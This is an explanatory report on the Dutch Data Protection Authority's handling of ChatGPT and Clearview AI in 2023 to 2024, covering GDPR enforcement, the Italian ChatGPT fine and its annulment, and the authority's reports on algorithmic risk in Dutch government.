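# The Dutch Data Protection Authority on ChatGPT and Clearview AI, 2023 to 2024

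## The regulator, its powers and the privacy law it applies

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, is the independent public body that enforces privacy law in the Netherlands. In January 2023 it also became the national coordinator of algorithm supervision. On 7 June 2023 it announced that it had written to OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, to ask how the company handles personal data. Bloomberg Law's *Dutch Watchdog Wants to Know How ChatGPT Handles Personal Data* (2023) reported this the same day. On 16 May 2024 the AP decided to fine Clearview AI, a New York firm that sells facial recognition to police forces, €30.5 million for its database of faces from the internet. It did not announce the decision until 3 September 2024, according to the law firm Hunton's note *Dutch Regulator Fines Clearview AI 30.5 Million Euros*.

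These actions differ considerably in legal force. OpenAI could answer the letter without any finding against it. As coordinator, the AP can warn, advise and bring other regulators together, but it cannot impose fines in that role. In the Clearview decision, the AP fined the company and ordered it to stop its violations. Both the letter and the fine are based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

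### The organisation and its means

The AP is an autonomous administrative body with its own legal personality. The government appoints its board on the recommendation of the Minister of Justice and Security, according to the law firm CMS's guide *GDPR Enforcement in the Netherlands* (2026). The board has a chair and two other members, who run the organisation jointly. Aleid Wolfsen was chair from 2016 until the summer of 2026, a period that covers all three actions. Geert Potjewijd succeeded him on 1 August 2026 for a five-year term, which the government can renew once. Potjewijd came from the law firm De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek, where he had worked for 27 years. He acted for TikTok and Uber there, according to DutchNews' *Big tech lawyer to chair Dutch privacy watchdog AP* (2026). The AP imposed its highest fine, €290 million, on Uber in 2024.

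Nearly all of the AP's money comes from the Ministry of Justice and Security. The AP's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2024* (2025), shows a total income of €37.5 million in 2023 and €46.3 million in 2024. CMS puts the 2026 budget at about €53.5 million. Staff grew from 252 full-time posts at the end of 2023 to 320 a year later, including temporary workers, and to 349 in 2025. Fines go to the state treasury, not to the AP. The Uber fine, which the company has said it will contest, is more than six times the AP's income in 2024.

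The board considered the growth insufficient. In *Jaarverslag 2024*, Wolfsen and his two colleagues wrote that they had almost no capacity for investigations on their own initiative and too few people to supervise algorithms and AI. They were particularly worried about AI because its privacy violations are often hard to see. People can complain when a company doesn't answer a request for their file, but they usually don't know when their data has gone into an AI system, so the regulator has to look for violations itself. The regulator had an interest in saying it was short of money, but a parliamentary committee of inquiry had also concluded that its budget was too small.

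The AP must look into each complaint to an appropriate degree, so even complaints about less serious problems take up staff time. In 2025 it received more than 13,500 complaints and tips, 75% more than the year before. Most were about organisations that would not disclose or delete the data they held on people, according to DutchNews' *Privacy complaints to Dutch watchdog jump 75% in a year* (2026).

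### What the GDPR asks of a company

**Personal data** are any information about an identified or identifiable person. This includes a name, and also an unlabelled photo of a face if someone can work out whose face it is.

The **controller** is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and it is responsible for what happens to that data. "Processing" covers almost anything done with data, from collecting to deleting it. The Dutch tennis association, the KNLTB, was the controller when it decided to sell its members' data to two sponsors. A computing firm that only stored the membership files on the KNLTB's instructions would have been a "processor", with lighter duties.

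Every controller needs a **legal basis**, one of the six grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or a legitimate interest. A web shop that uses a customer's address to deliver a parcel can rely on the contract. The tennis association relied on legitimate interest and had not asked its members for consent.

That last ground is the most elastic of the six, and the natural one for a company that gathers data about people it has never dealt with. The controller has to get through three steps:

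1. **Interest.** It must have a lawful interest in the processing, its own or somebody else's.
2. **Necessity.** It must need the data for that interest, so that no less intrusive means would do as well.
3. **Balance.** Its interest must not give way to the interests and fundamental rights of the people concerned.

A shopkeeper who points a camera at the till to deter theft will normally pass all three tests. If he puts one in the fitting room, his interest is the same, but his customers' privacy outweighs it.

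The AP long read the interest step more strictly than this, holding that a purely commercial interest could never be legitimate. The tennis association therefore failed at that step, before any balancing of interests. The Court of Justice of the EU rejected the AP's reading on 4 October 2024, ruling that a commercial interest can be legitimate if it is not contrary to the law. It left necessity and balance in the tennis case to the Amsterdam district court. Meijer and Brand, in *New chair of the Netherlands’ DPA*, describe Wolfsen's reading of legitimate interest as having been a source of major controversy. The AP wrote to OpenAI and decided on the Clearview fine before the ruling, while it still held the stricter view.

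Article 9 prohibits the processing of "special categories" of data, such as data on health or religion, and of **biometric data**, meaning measurements of the body, when the purpose is to identify someone. A controller then needs both a ground from Article 6 and an exception from Article 9, such as explicit consent. An ordinary photo is not itself biometric data, but software can produce biometric data from it by measuring the face and turning it into a code that can pick out that person among others. The prohibition also applies to an employer who has staff clock in by fingerprint. Dutch law makes an exception for security, which parliament has since narrowed. Staatsblad's *Verzamelwet gegevensbescherming* (2026), an act of 10 June 2026, requires the use to be necessary for a weighty public interest in lawful access to, for instance, a building or an information system.

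Two further duties require controllers to give people information about their data. Under the **duty to inform**, a controller must tell people who it is, which data it uses, for what purpose and on which legal basis. Article 14 extends this duty to data obtained from somewhere other than the person, except where informing everyone would take disproportionate effort. The AP fined Netflix €4.75 million in 2024, partly because its privacy statement did not explain clearly enough what it did with customers' data. Under the **right of access** in Article 15, a controller must tell anyone who asks whether it holds data on them and give them a copy, normally within a month. Netflix also gave too little information to customers who asked what it had collected about them.

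### Companies abroad and the one-stop shop

Under Article 3(2), the GDPR applies to a company with no EU office if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, as an American web shop does when it lists prices in euros and ships to Utrecht. It also applies if the company monitors what people do while they are in the EU, as an advertising firm does when it tracks Dutch readers from one website to the next. A company covered in either way must normally appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators and citizens can contact.

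When a company has an EU base, the GDPR's "one-stop shop" makes the regulator in the country of its main EU establishment lead the case, and the others contribute. More than 170 French Uber drivers complained to a French human-rights group, and their complaints went to the AP because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The AP investigated together with its French counterpart and consulted the other European regulators on its decision before it fined Uber. The Irish regulator led the TikTok case, which ended in a €530 million fine, and the AP cooperated.

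The lead regulator must send a draft decision to the other regulators concerned, who have four weeks to object. If the regulators cannot agree, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the EU's national privacy regulators coordinate.

A company without an EU base cannot use the one-stop shop. Each national regulator may act against it for what it does to people in that country, so it can be fined several times. Hunton notes that the French regulator and others had fined Clearview before the AP did. An EU office gives a company the advantage of a single main regulator, but it can also mean that another country's regulator makes the decision instead of the AP.

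### From a question to a fine

Most of the AP's work does not lead to a formal decision. In 2024 it recorded 2,213 mediation talks, conversations and letters in which it explained the rules to organisations or pressed them to comply, up from 677 in 2023. It also completed or ran ten national and six international investigations that year, and its enforcement files consisted of seven reprimands, four orders subject to a penalty and six fines.

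A **request for information** is near the bottom of this scale. It has some legal force, although it is not an accusation. In its fining rules, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023) lists failure to cooperate with the regulator among the violations for which a company can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The next step is an **investigation**, in which the AP gathers facts from the company and elsewhere. The AP may open one in response to complaints or on its own initiative, and the Clearview case had elements of both, according to EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. It is not always clear whether the AP is investigating or only asking questions. In a letter of 11 October 2023, four months after the letter to OpenAI, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023) wrote that it had asked the company for clarification and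 that "this *onderzoek*" was under way. The Dutch word can mean either an informal inquiry or a formal investigation, so it is unclear from the phrase which one OpenAI faced.

If the AP thinks it has found a violation, it sends the company a draft report of its findings. The company can reply on both the facts and the law, and the AP responds to that reply in the final version of the report. The AP decides on a sanction only after hearing the company.

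The AP can issue a **reprimand** for a minor breach, or where a fine would be disproportionate. An **order subject to a penalty** requires a company to end an ongoing violation by a set date, and the company owes money only if it doesn't. A **fine** punishes what has already happened. The AP can combine fines and orders. It fined Clearview and added four orders, with penalties of up to €5.1 million in total, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024).

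The maximum fine for the most serious violations is €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The 4% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so the maximum is €400 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion and €20 million for a start-up with hardly any revenue. This maximum applies to breaches of the rules on legal basis, biometric data, the duty to inform and the right of access. When several breaches concern the same or linked processing, the total fine may not exceed the maximum for the most serious breach, but fines for separate conduct can add up to more.

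Within those limits, the AP calculates fines for companies under EDPB guidelines, considering factors such as the seriousness and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, intent and cooperation. It has its own scale for public bodies, with far smaller amounts. That scale shows how the AP ranks the duties. A breach of Article 9, which covers biometric data, is in the top category, with a starting point of €725,000. Processing without a legal basis is one category lower, at €525,000.

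A company that disagrees with a fine must first lodge an objection with the AP within six weeks. A different department then reviews the case and can reduce or withdraw the fine. After that the company can go to court, which does not always uphold the AP's decision. In October 2024 the district court in The Hague cut a fine on the police from €50,000 to €30,000. The police had used camera cars in Rotterdam during the pandemic without first assessing the privacy risks.

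Companies have often gone to court over publication as well, and the AP could not publish its decision until that dispute was over. Since 1 September 2026, the law has required the AP to publish its sanctions, with some exceptions, no sooner than ten working days after notifying the offender. A request to the court for interim relief still suspends publication.

Clearview lodged no objection to the fine, and the AP says the company therefore can no longer appeal against it, according to ABC News' *Clearview AI fined $33.7 million by Dutch data protection watchdog*.

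## The questions put to OpenAI about ChatGPT

In its June 2023 letter, the AP asked OpenAI, among other things, whether and how it trains its model on the questions people type into ChatGPT. It also asked how the company collects and uses personal data from the internet. The AP was concerned that what ChatGPT writes about a person can be wrong, outdated or offensive, and didn't know whether OpenAI could correct or delete it. According to the AP's statement, reprinted by the trade site Security Management, ChatGPT had 1.5 million Dutch users in the first four months after its launch.

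### Why a language model makes them difficult

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. During training, the developer adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, to improve the model's predictions. The finished model consists of those numbers and does not contain a separate file on each person named in the text.

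Someone who asks ChatGPT for advice about a marital quarrel also reveals information about their spouse, who has not agreed to this. If OpenAI trains on that conversation, deleting the stored chat afterwards does not remove its influence from the model's parameters. Part of the AP's question, whether OpenAI trains on personal data, already had a public answer. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, OpenAI had promised EU citizens a form to refuse the use of their data in training so that it could bring ChatGPT back online in Italy in April 2023. The company would hardly have needed this form if it did not train on personal data.

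A developer that collects text from the internet has no contact with the people whose data it contains. The Landsadvocaat (State Advocate), the law firm that acts for the Dutch government, wrote in its legal analysis *Gebruik generatieve AI-tools* (2023) that asking them all for consent is therefore practically impossible. It added that scraped text very probably includes special categories of data, because the EU's Court of Justice counts information from which someone can deduce, for instance, a person's sexual orientation. The State Advocate saw no sign that developers were actively relying on the disproportionate-effort exception to the duty to inform.

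Wrong answers are hard to correct because there may be no wrong record behind them. The model composes a likely sentence about a person, which can be false even if every source was true. Lawyers disagreed on whether the model itself contains personal data. Some researchers pointed out that reverse engineering can reveal training data, and concluded that privacy rights apply to the model. Others replied that the model holds only statistical correlations. On that view, people have rights over the training text and the answers, but not over the model.

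### A letter instead of a block

Italy's regulator, the Garante, had already gone much further. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It conditionally lifted the ban, and the service returned on 28 April. OpenAI also changed its stated legal basis for training from performance of a contract to legitimate interest.

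On 1 May Van Raan, a member of parliament for the Party for the Animals, asked whether the Netherlands should treat ChatGPT the way Italy had. Franc Weerwind, the minister for Legal Protection, replied on 30 May. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Raan (PvdD)* (2023), he declined to ask the AP for urgent advice on a block because the AP was already assessing the matter with its European counterparts. He also confirmed that OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU, so the AP could have acted alone, as the Garante did.

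Van Raan asked further questions on 8 June, the day after the AP announced its letter. He cited an article in the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* and asked whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on millions of documents from the website Docplayer.nl, which contained many citizen service numbers, tax returns and CVs. Weerwind (2023) replied on 21 August in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het aan banden leggen van ChatGPT vanwege privacyzorgen*. He shared the concern about ChatGPT's compliance but had no information of his own, and said the regulators had to judge whether the processing was lawful. When asked to press the AP for a quick ruling and a possible block, he pointed to the letter the AP had already sent.

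Weerwind passed on the best available explanation for the AP's choice of a letter, which is that generative AI crosses borders and the AP attached great value to joint European action. A letter let the AP gather facts without committing itself before the other European authorities did. Its shortage of staff for its own investigations may also have mattered, although the AP did not mention this in its statement. The drawback was that a letter put no visible pressure on OpenAI. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the Italian block with bringing about a new privacy notice and an opt-out from training within weeks.

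The AP made few details of its letter to OpenAI public, and its statement gave neither a deadline nor a list of documents. The British regulator, the ICO (2023), sent OpenAI ten requests on 15 June in a letter that is public. It asked for the company's privacy risk assessments, a complete list of the open-source datasets used in training, and the names of third parties that had supplied personal data. It also asked how OpenAI tested whether someone could extract personal data from the model, how it filtered answers, and how many complaints it had received from people in the UK. OpenAI had three weeks to reply. If it didn't, the ICO could issue a formal notice, which it would be an offence to ignore. In October the regulator of the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate sent 79 questions about whether the processing was lawful, with particular attention to data on race, religion and health,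 according to IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023).

No reply from OpenAI to the AP has become public, and neither has any finding by the AP about ChatGPT.

### The European taskforce and the move to Ireland

The EDPB set up a ChatGPT taskforce on 13 April 2023, in response to the Italian block, to help national regulators exchange information and coordinate enforcement. It drew up a joint list of questions, according to The Decoder's *EU data watchdogs tell OpenAI there's more work to do on ChatGPT*. By October the AP was describing its own inquiry as part of this effort, with the regulators agreeing to align their scope and answers through the taskforce.

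OpenAI opened a Dublin office in September 2023 and made its Irish subsidiary the controller for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland from 15 February 2024, as ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reported. This change brought the company under the one-stop shop, with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) as the lead authority. The AP had been free to decide on ChatGPT by itself for the eight months between its letter and the change.

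The taskforce published its findings three months later in the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024). They were preliminary because the national investigations were still running. The clearest was that OpenAI's warnings to users help prevent misunderstanding but don't satisfy the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). The taskforce also wanted developers to tell users explicitly that a fluent answer may be biased or made up. On the AP's doubt about correction, the taskforce noted that OpenAI suggests erasure when correction is technically too difficult. Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* takes this to mean that people can stop ChatGPT from repeating a falsehood about them but cannot get it corrected.

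A Dutch complaint shows in more detail what OpenAI can do. On 17 June 2023, ten days after the AP announced its letter, someone asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used in training and the legal basis for using it. They were dissatisfied with the response and complained to the AP in October. The AP sent the complaint to the DPC in Dublin on 2 April 2024, and the DPC first wrote to OpenAI about it almost six months later.

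The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that it does not link its training text to identities and has no index like a search engine's. OpenAI can search for an exact identifier, such as an email address, but that won't find every passage about a person. It searched for the complainant's address and found nothing. It promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. Neither step changed existing models. The Commission invited the complainant to object, received no reply, and treated the complaint as settled and withdrawn. It made no finding on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training.

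The DPC has taken stronger action against other AI developers. In 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year, and it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from using posts to train the chatbot Grok. In February 2026 it opened a formal inquiry into X over sexualised images made with Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2026), but it has announced no such inquiry into OpenAI.

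### The Italian fine and its annulment

Only the Garante reached a final decision in a case about ChatGPT's launch. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Its charges included training without first identifying a legal basis, giving people poor information, not checking ages and failing to report the March 2023 breach. Regulators in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had also opened investigations, but by March 2026 none had published a decision, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

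On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision without examining any of the charges. The judge found that the Garante had lawfully opened proceedings in January 2024 but should have handed them to Ireland after 15 February. She relied on a non-binding 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a company that sets up an EU base during a case benefits from the one-stop shop unless the regulator has already taken its final decision.

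The Garante argued that this covered only continuing violations, and that it could still punish those that had ended before Ireland's regulator became the lead authority. The judge disagreed, because under that reading courts would have to decide what kind of violation it was before they knew which regulator was competent, and one case could be split among several authorities.

Christakis and Monga (2026) find this unpersuasive in *Establish, Then Escape?*. They argue that Ireland's authority comes from OpenAI's establishment there, so it may not cover conduct that ended before OpenAI set up in Ireland. If so, no regulator can punish what OpenAI did at the launch. The judge did not address this problem, and Christakis and Monga suggest that the Court of Justice may have to. In March 2026 the Garante had not yet decided whether to appeal, and no appeal has become public since.

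If other courts follow the Rome ruling, a formal Dutch investigation would have had to reach a final decision within eight months of the June 2023 letter for that decision to stand. The Garante took nineteen months to go from its block to its fine, so a Dutch investigation would probably not have led to a lasting fine. A temporary block could have worked in the time available, as it did in Italy.

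### The AP's position on generative AI since 2023

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) set out its view of the law in advice to the government, in its letter of 11 October, *Concept-standpunt gebruik online generatieve AI Rijksoverheid* (2023). It thought developers were unlikely to have a legal basis for scraping personal data from the internet, and added that nobody checks whether the text is true when it is collected. If anyone can download a model, a correction may never reach all its users. The government intended to advise its staff against using online generative AI unless suppliers met the legal requirements. The AP found "advise against" too weak and wanted a binding rule banning such use unless everyone involved could show compliance with the GDPR.

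The State Advocate had completed his analysis for the Interior Ministry the day before and was less pessimistic about the law. He concluded that nothing in the GDPR fundamentally prevents the development of generative AI, and that a developer can rely on legitimate interest under certain conditions. Meeting the other requirements would take substantial investment in technical and organisational measures. He and the AP disagreed partly because the AP did not then accept a purely commercial interest as legitimate, a difference he noted in a footnote. His practical advice was still close to the AP's. He said government staff should not use these tools until regulators had given further guidance. According to the Rijkskennisinstituten, the government's research institutes, a new government position of April 2025 left more room for innovation and put the opportunities first.

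In May 2024 the AP published guidance telling companies and private individuals that scraping personal data is almost always unlawful. Five months later, the Court of Justice's ruling on commercial interests removed the simplest argument for that conclusion but did not make scraping lawful.

In 2024 the AP warned about the use of chatbots at work after receiving reports of several leaks. In one, a family doctor's assistant had entered patients' details into a ChatGPT-based program, which stored them on the technology company's servers, according to a Dutch News report quoted by PogoWasRight. The AP did not have to wait for the Irish regulator in such cases, because a Dutch employer is responsible for what its staff do with patient data.

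European guidance has moved towards allowing AI training on the basis of legitimate interest, with conditions. In December 2024, at Ireland's request, the EDPB (2024) issued an opinion on when an AI model counts as anonymous and how developers can justify training. On 7 July 2026 it published draft guidelines on scraping for generative AI. These also cover companies that buy ready-made datasets, according to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean for AI Training Datasets?* (2026). According to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, consent is generally unworkable at this scale, and legitimate interest is the main legal basis, subject to the three-part test. Developers must publish detailed privacy notices and let people opt out before collection, even when they need not notify each person.

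The AP consulted on its vision of generative AI in May 2025 and published the final version on 5 February 2026. It saw opportunities in the technology but warned of a "Wild West" and of dependence on American companies. In July it published legal guidance for developers, nearly three years after the State Advocate had advised the government to wait for such guidance. According to Digital Government's *Working with generative AI?* (2026), the AP presents the guidance as an initial interpretation of the GDPR, covering the collection, cleaning and storage of data and the use of personal data in training. An accompanying checklist for organisations that buy or use generative AI includes among its main questions whether the application could work without any personal data.

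## Coordinating the supervision of algorithms and reporting on their risks

The AP wrote to OpenAI as a privacy regulator. Since January 2023 it has also coordinated the supervision of algorithms in the Netherlands, whether or not they use personal data. The Dutch government uses "algorithm" to mean any set of rules that a computer follows automatically to solve a problem or answer a question, so the term covers both a municipality's simple scorecard for benefit fraud and a self-learning AI system.

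### The benefits scandal and the plan of December 2022

In the childcare benefits scandal, Dutch tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and made them repay their benefits. An algorithm had selected people for fraud checks based on nationality, family composition and salary, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch data protection watchdog starts monitoring "dangerous algorithms"* (2023).

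Nas and Ouburg (2022), in *Inrichting algoritmetoezicht*, a study for the Interior Ministry, call the decision to set up an algorithm supervisor a direct result of the outcry. In December 2021 the parties forming a new government agreed that a supervisor should ensure algorithms were checked for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness. A year later, State Secretary Alexandra van Huffelen sent parliament the plan in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2022). The plan tasked the AP with spotting risks that cut across sectors, strengthening cooperation between regulators, and working towards a shared interpretation of the rules.

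The AP set up the Department for the Coordination of Algorithmic Oversight (DCA) to do this work. The government allotted it €1 million in 2023, rising to €3.6 million a year from 2026. Nas and Ouburg estimated that €1 million would pay for about 6.5 full-time staff, and they expected no visible improvement in supervision in the first year. The government also gave the AP a new €2.61 million a year to supervise algorithms under the GDPR, more than twice what it gave for coordination in 2023.

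Parliament asked whether the AP could now overrule other regulators. In May, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2023) replied in a second letter under the same title that the AP could not, because each regulator decides how to use its own powers. If a hospital's algorithm processes patients' data, both the AP and the health inspectorate may be able to act, and they have to agree on who does what. The DCA also cannot order an organisation to switch off an algorithm. The plan left any new powers for later, since they would need legislation.

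Wolfsen, the AP's chair, described the role more boldly, warning businesses that the AP "can see everything", according to DutchNews.nl's *‘Dangerous’ algorithms to be monitored by data protection watchdog* (2023). The AP's privacy investigators can demand a great deal of information, but the new department depended largely on what other regulators, organisations and journalists revealed.

### Why a privacy regulator?

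According to Nas and Ouburg, the government chose the AP mainly because it wanted the supervisor to start quickly. A better reason was that privacy law applies in every sector, so the AP already dealt with hospitals, banks and town halls. Another was that many risky algorithms process personal data, and when the DCA finds one, the AP's own investigators can pursue the case under the GDPR.

An algorithm can harm people without processing their personal data, for instance by sending police to some neighbourhoods more than others. Nas and Ouburg pointed out that if the government gave the DCA powers through the Dutch GDPR act, those powers would be limited to privacy law. Expertise is also a problem, because judging a trading algorithm or a diagnostic tool requires knowledge of markets or medicine, which the financial regulators and the health inspectorate have. Many of the experts the ministry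 consulted in November 2022 thought no single body could supervise all algorithms.

These objections count more against a single powerful supervisor than against a coordinator, which is what the ministry chose. Its choice disappointed the people who had campaigned for a supervisor. Before the 2021 elections, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, together with Amnesty and others, had persuaded nine parties to sign a pact on the subject. Its *The secret services’ reign of confusion, rogue mayors, racist tech* (2023) noted that the AP would neither handle complaints nor enforce anything in its new role, and asked whom the supervisor was for if citizens could not turn to it. The member of parliament Renske Leijten made a similar point in March 2023 in *Motie van het lid Leijten* (Leijten, 2023), which called the AP an "expertise centre" and not an algorithm supervisor.

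The ministry had considered a complaints desk, but its experts doubted that it would be worth the cost and feared that too many desks would confuse citizens. That worry is reasonable, but without the desk the DCA had no direct source of information about people harmed by algorithms.

### July 2023: algorithms that nobody had listed

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) published its first risk report in July 2023 and planned a new edition every six months. The main point of *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2023) was that nobody could tell which algorithms were the most worrying, because there was no overview of the ones in use. The AP wanted government organisations to draw up a full list of their algorithms in the first half of 2024, with each one's risks and likely class under the coming AI Act.

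The high-risk algorithms would then go into the national algorithm register, a public website that the Interior Ministry had launched in December 2022. The AP wanted their registration to be mandatory, with a deadline. By the end of June 2023 the register held about 120 algorithms, mainly from large municipalities. Some carried little risk, such as a program that adds document numbers to decisions.

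As examples of the problem, the AP cited systems used by the police, banks and municipalities. The police's Crime Anticipation System divides the country into 125-metre squares and predicts where people will report crimes. It relies mainly on earlier reports and public statistics such as income and household composition. Residents of some neighbourhoods report crime more readily than others, and the statistics can be a proxy for ethnicity, so the system may direct officers towards certain groups too often. Their deployment can change what people report, which affects the next prediction. The Court of Audit had found in 2022 that the police did not properly monitor the system for bias. The AP asked for an up-to-date public list of the system's variables, which the police had last disclosed in 2021 after a freedom of information request.

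Banks use algorithms to find payments that may involve money laundering, and employees review the payments the software stops. The banks test the software for bias but do not systematically publish which tests they use. Municipal systems for detecting benefit fraud might rate a hairdresser as a higher risk than a lawyer, based on past experience or on indicators whose origin nobody knows. Anyone such a system flags has great difficulty finding out why.

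The DCA took much of its evidence from others, including the Court of Audit, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the press, and it expressly did not assess whether the systems broke the GDPR. The report is therefore more useful as a summary of known problems than as a source of new ones. Still, a case from June 2023 supports its main point. The education minister stopped a fraud detection algorithm at DUO, the student finance agency, after journalists had investigated whether it discriminated. DUO's own controls had not given warning in time. The AP later acted on the DUO algorithm under the GDPR, which its coordinating role would not have allowed.

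### Winter 2023/2024: incidents and a master plan

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) drew on discussions with more than 100 organisations for the second edition of its *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands*. It cautiously estimated that the risks had grown over the past year, mainly because organisations were adopting generative AI faster than they were learning to control it.

The OECD's monitor showed a roughly tenfold rise in AI incidents in a year. It counts incidents in news articles, so part of the rise may reflect the attention that ChatGPT drew to AI. The AP acknowledged this attention but thought that the known incidents were probably a small share of the total. It had less information about incidents in the Netherlands. Only a few Dutch regulators received complaints or tips about algorithms, possibly because people often did not know that an algorithm was involved and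 organisations had no duty to report incidents.

Discrimination by an algorithm can be hard to establish even when someone files a complaint. A student at VU Amsterdam believed that anti-cheating software for exams failed to recognise her face because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights first found enough evidence to presume discrimination, but ruled against her after the university showed that she had had no more trouble than other students. The dating app Breeze asked the Institute on its own initiative how it could correct its matching algorithm. The Institute concluded that Breeze had to adapt the algorithm so that users saw people with dark skin or of non-Dutch origin as often as others. The AP praised Breeze for asking early.

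Its main recommendation was a national "master plan" for algorithms and AI, which it compared to the Delta plan, the Dutch flood defence programme. The plan would cover human control, the security of systems, organisations' control over their own algorithms, national infrastructure and expertise, and international standards. For generative AI, the AP wanted European supervision of the underlying models and the companies that develop them. The comparison conveyed urgency, but the AP could only ask the government to act on the plan. Half a year later, it asked the government to revise its 2019 AI strategy.

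### Summer 2024: disinformation, democratic control and random samples

In the third edition of its *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) turned to risks to democracy. Generative AI lets malicious people produce disinformation on a large scale, while large platforms were employing fewer Dutch-speaking moderators. The AP conceded that the effect on democracy was difficult to measure and called for continued monitoring.

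The AP had firmer evidence on local government, which uses most of the AI systems in the public sector. Surveys showed that municipal organisations had limited oversight of their own systems and that council members doubted they knew enough about AI. Only a few local audit offices had looked into the subject, and they had done so only occasionally. A council can hardly control a system if the municipality does not have a clear view of it. The AP suggested national support, for example through centres of expertise.

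If an organisation uses a model to detect fraud and checks only the people the model selects, it learns nothing about everyone else. The AP therefore recommended considering a random sample alongside the model, to monitor discrimination, measure how well the model works and discover new types of fraud.

An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Groups A and B each have 5,000 benefit recipients and an error rate of 4%. A model selects 1,000 people for a check, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. If its choices within each group are no better than chance, inspectors find 32 errors in group A and 8 in group B. Group A seems to have four times as many errors, although the two groups have the same number. If the agency trains its next model on these results, it may select even more people from group A.

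Now suppose the agency checks 1,000 people chosen at random from all 10,000. About 500 come from each group, and inspectors find about 20 errors in each, so the apparent difference between the groups disappears. The sample also shows that the model is no better than random selection at finding errors, because both methods found about 40 in 1,000 checks.

In this simple case, an analyst could have noticed the mistake without a sample, since 32 out of 800 and 8 out of 200 are both 4%. That calculation fails when a model is good at picking out risky people within a group, because the people it selects are not typical of the rest.

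In a random sample with these numbers, chance alone could easily put the errors found in each group anywhere between about 11 and 29, so the agency would probably notice a fourfold difference but could miss a small one. The sample doesn't help if inspectors search one group's files more thoroughly. It also means checking people who have given no cause for suspicion, which is a real drawback when the check is intrusive. The AP recognised that the design would depend on the context.

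### The Court of Audit's count

There was no overview of AI in Dutch central government until October 2024, when the Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. The Court asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had tried out in the past five years, and they reported 433. Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were current experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status.

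Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5%, were in the algorithm register. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, since not every system has to be registered and many were experiments. But even if all 22 were among the 120 systems in use, more than four in five of those 120 were missing from the register. For 54% of all systems, the organisations could not show that they had weighed the risks. They had not assessed the risks of a third of the systems they themselves considered high-risk.

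The Court relied on the organisations' own answers and did not check them. It also noticed that they had an incentive to rate systems below high risk to avoid the AI Act's strict requirements. The count covers only AI in central government, whereas the AP had asked for a list of all government algorithms. The count still supports the AP's diagnosis of July 2023 and suggests that the AP's advice had not had the intended effect. After the first half of 2024 had passed, the Court still described its own work as a first insight.

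The government had followed part of the advice. In a third letter under the same title, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2023) reported that the register had grown to more than 235 algorithms by December 2023 and confirmed that the DCA's budget would double to €2 million. But the ministry was still only considering a legal duty to register, and the AP repeated its call for one in the summer of 2024.

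In January 2025, State Secretary Szabó defended the low number of registrations (Ergin and Szabó, *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken*, 2025). He said that registration took time and staff, and that all ministries had promised to register at least their high-risk systems by the end of the year. He did not share the Court's concern about the incentive to rate systems' risks too low, because a regulator would be able to punish wrong classifications under the AI Act. The government had not yet decided which regulators would do this.

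### Who should enforce the AI Act

Unlike the coordinating role, the AI Act provides enforceable rules for AI systems, whether or not they process personal data. It bans some practices, including scraping faces for recognition databases, and sets requirements for high-risk uses such as deciding who gets a benefit. Regulators can impose heavy fines for violations.

In November 2024 the AP and the national inspectorate for digital infrastructure, the RDI, advised the government on how to divide the supervision of AI. They wanted to keep existing arrangements where possible, so the inspectorates for toys or medical devices would also supervise the AI in those products. The AP would supervise most other high-risk uses, except in areas such as finance and critical infrastructure, and would coordinate all the supervision with the RDI. This follows the 2022 experts' conclusion that sector knowledge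 matters, but it would also give the AP itself a much larger job.

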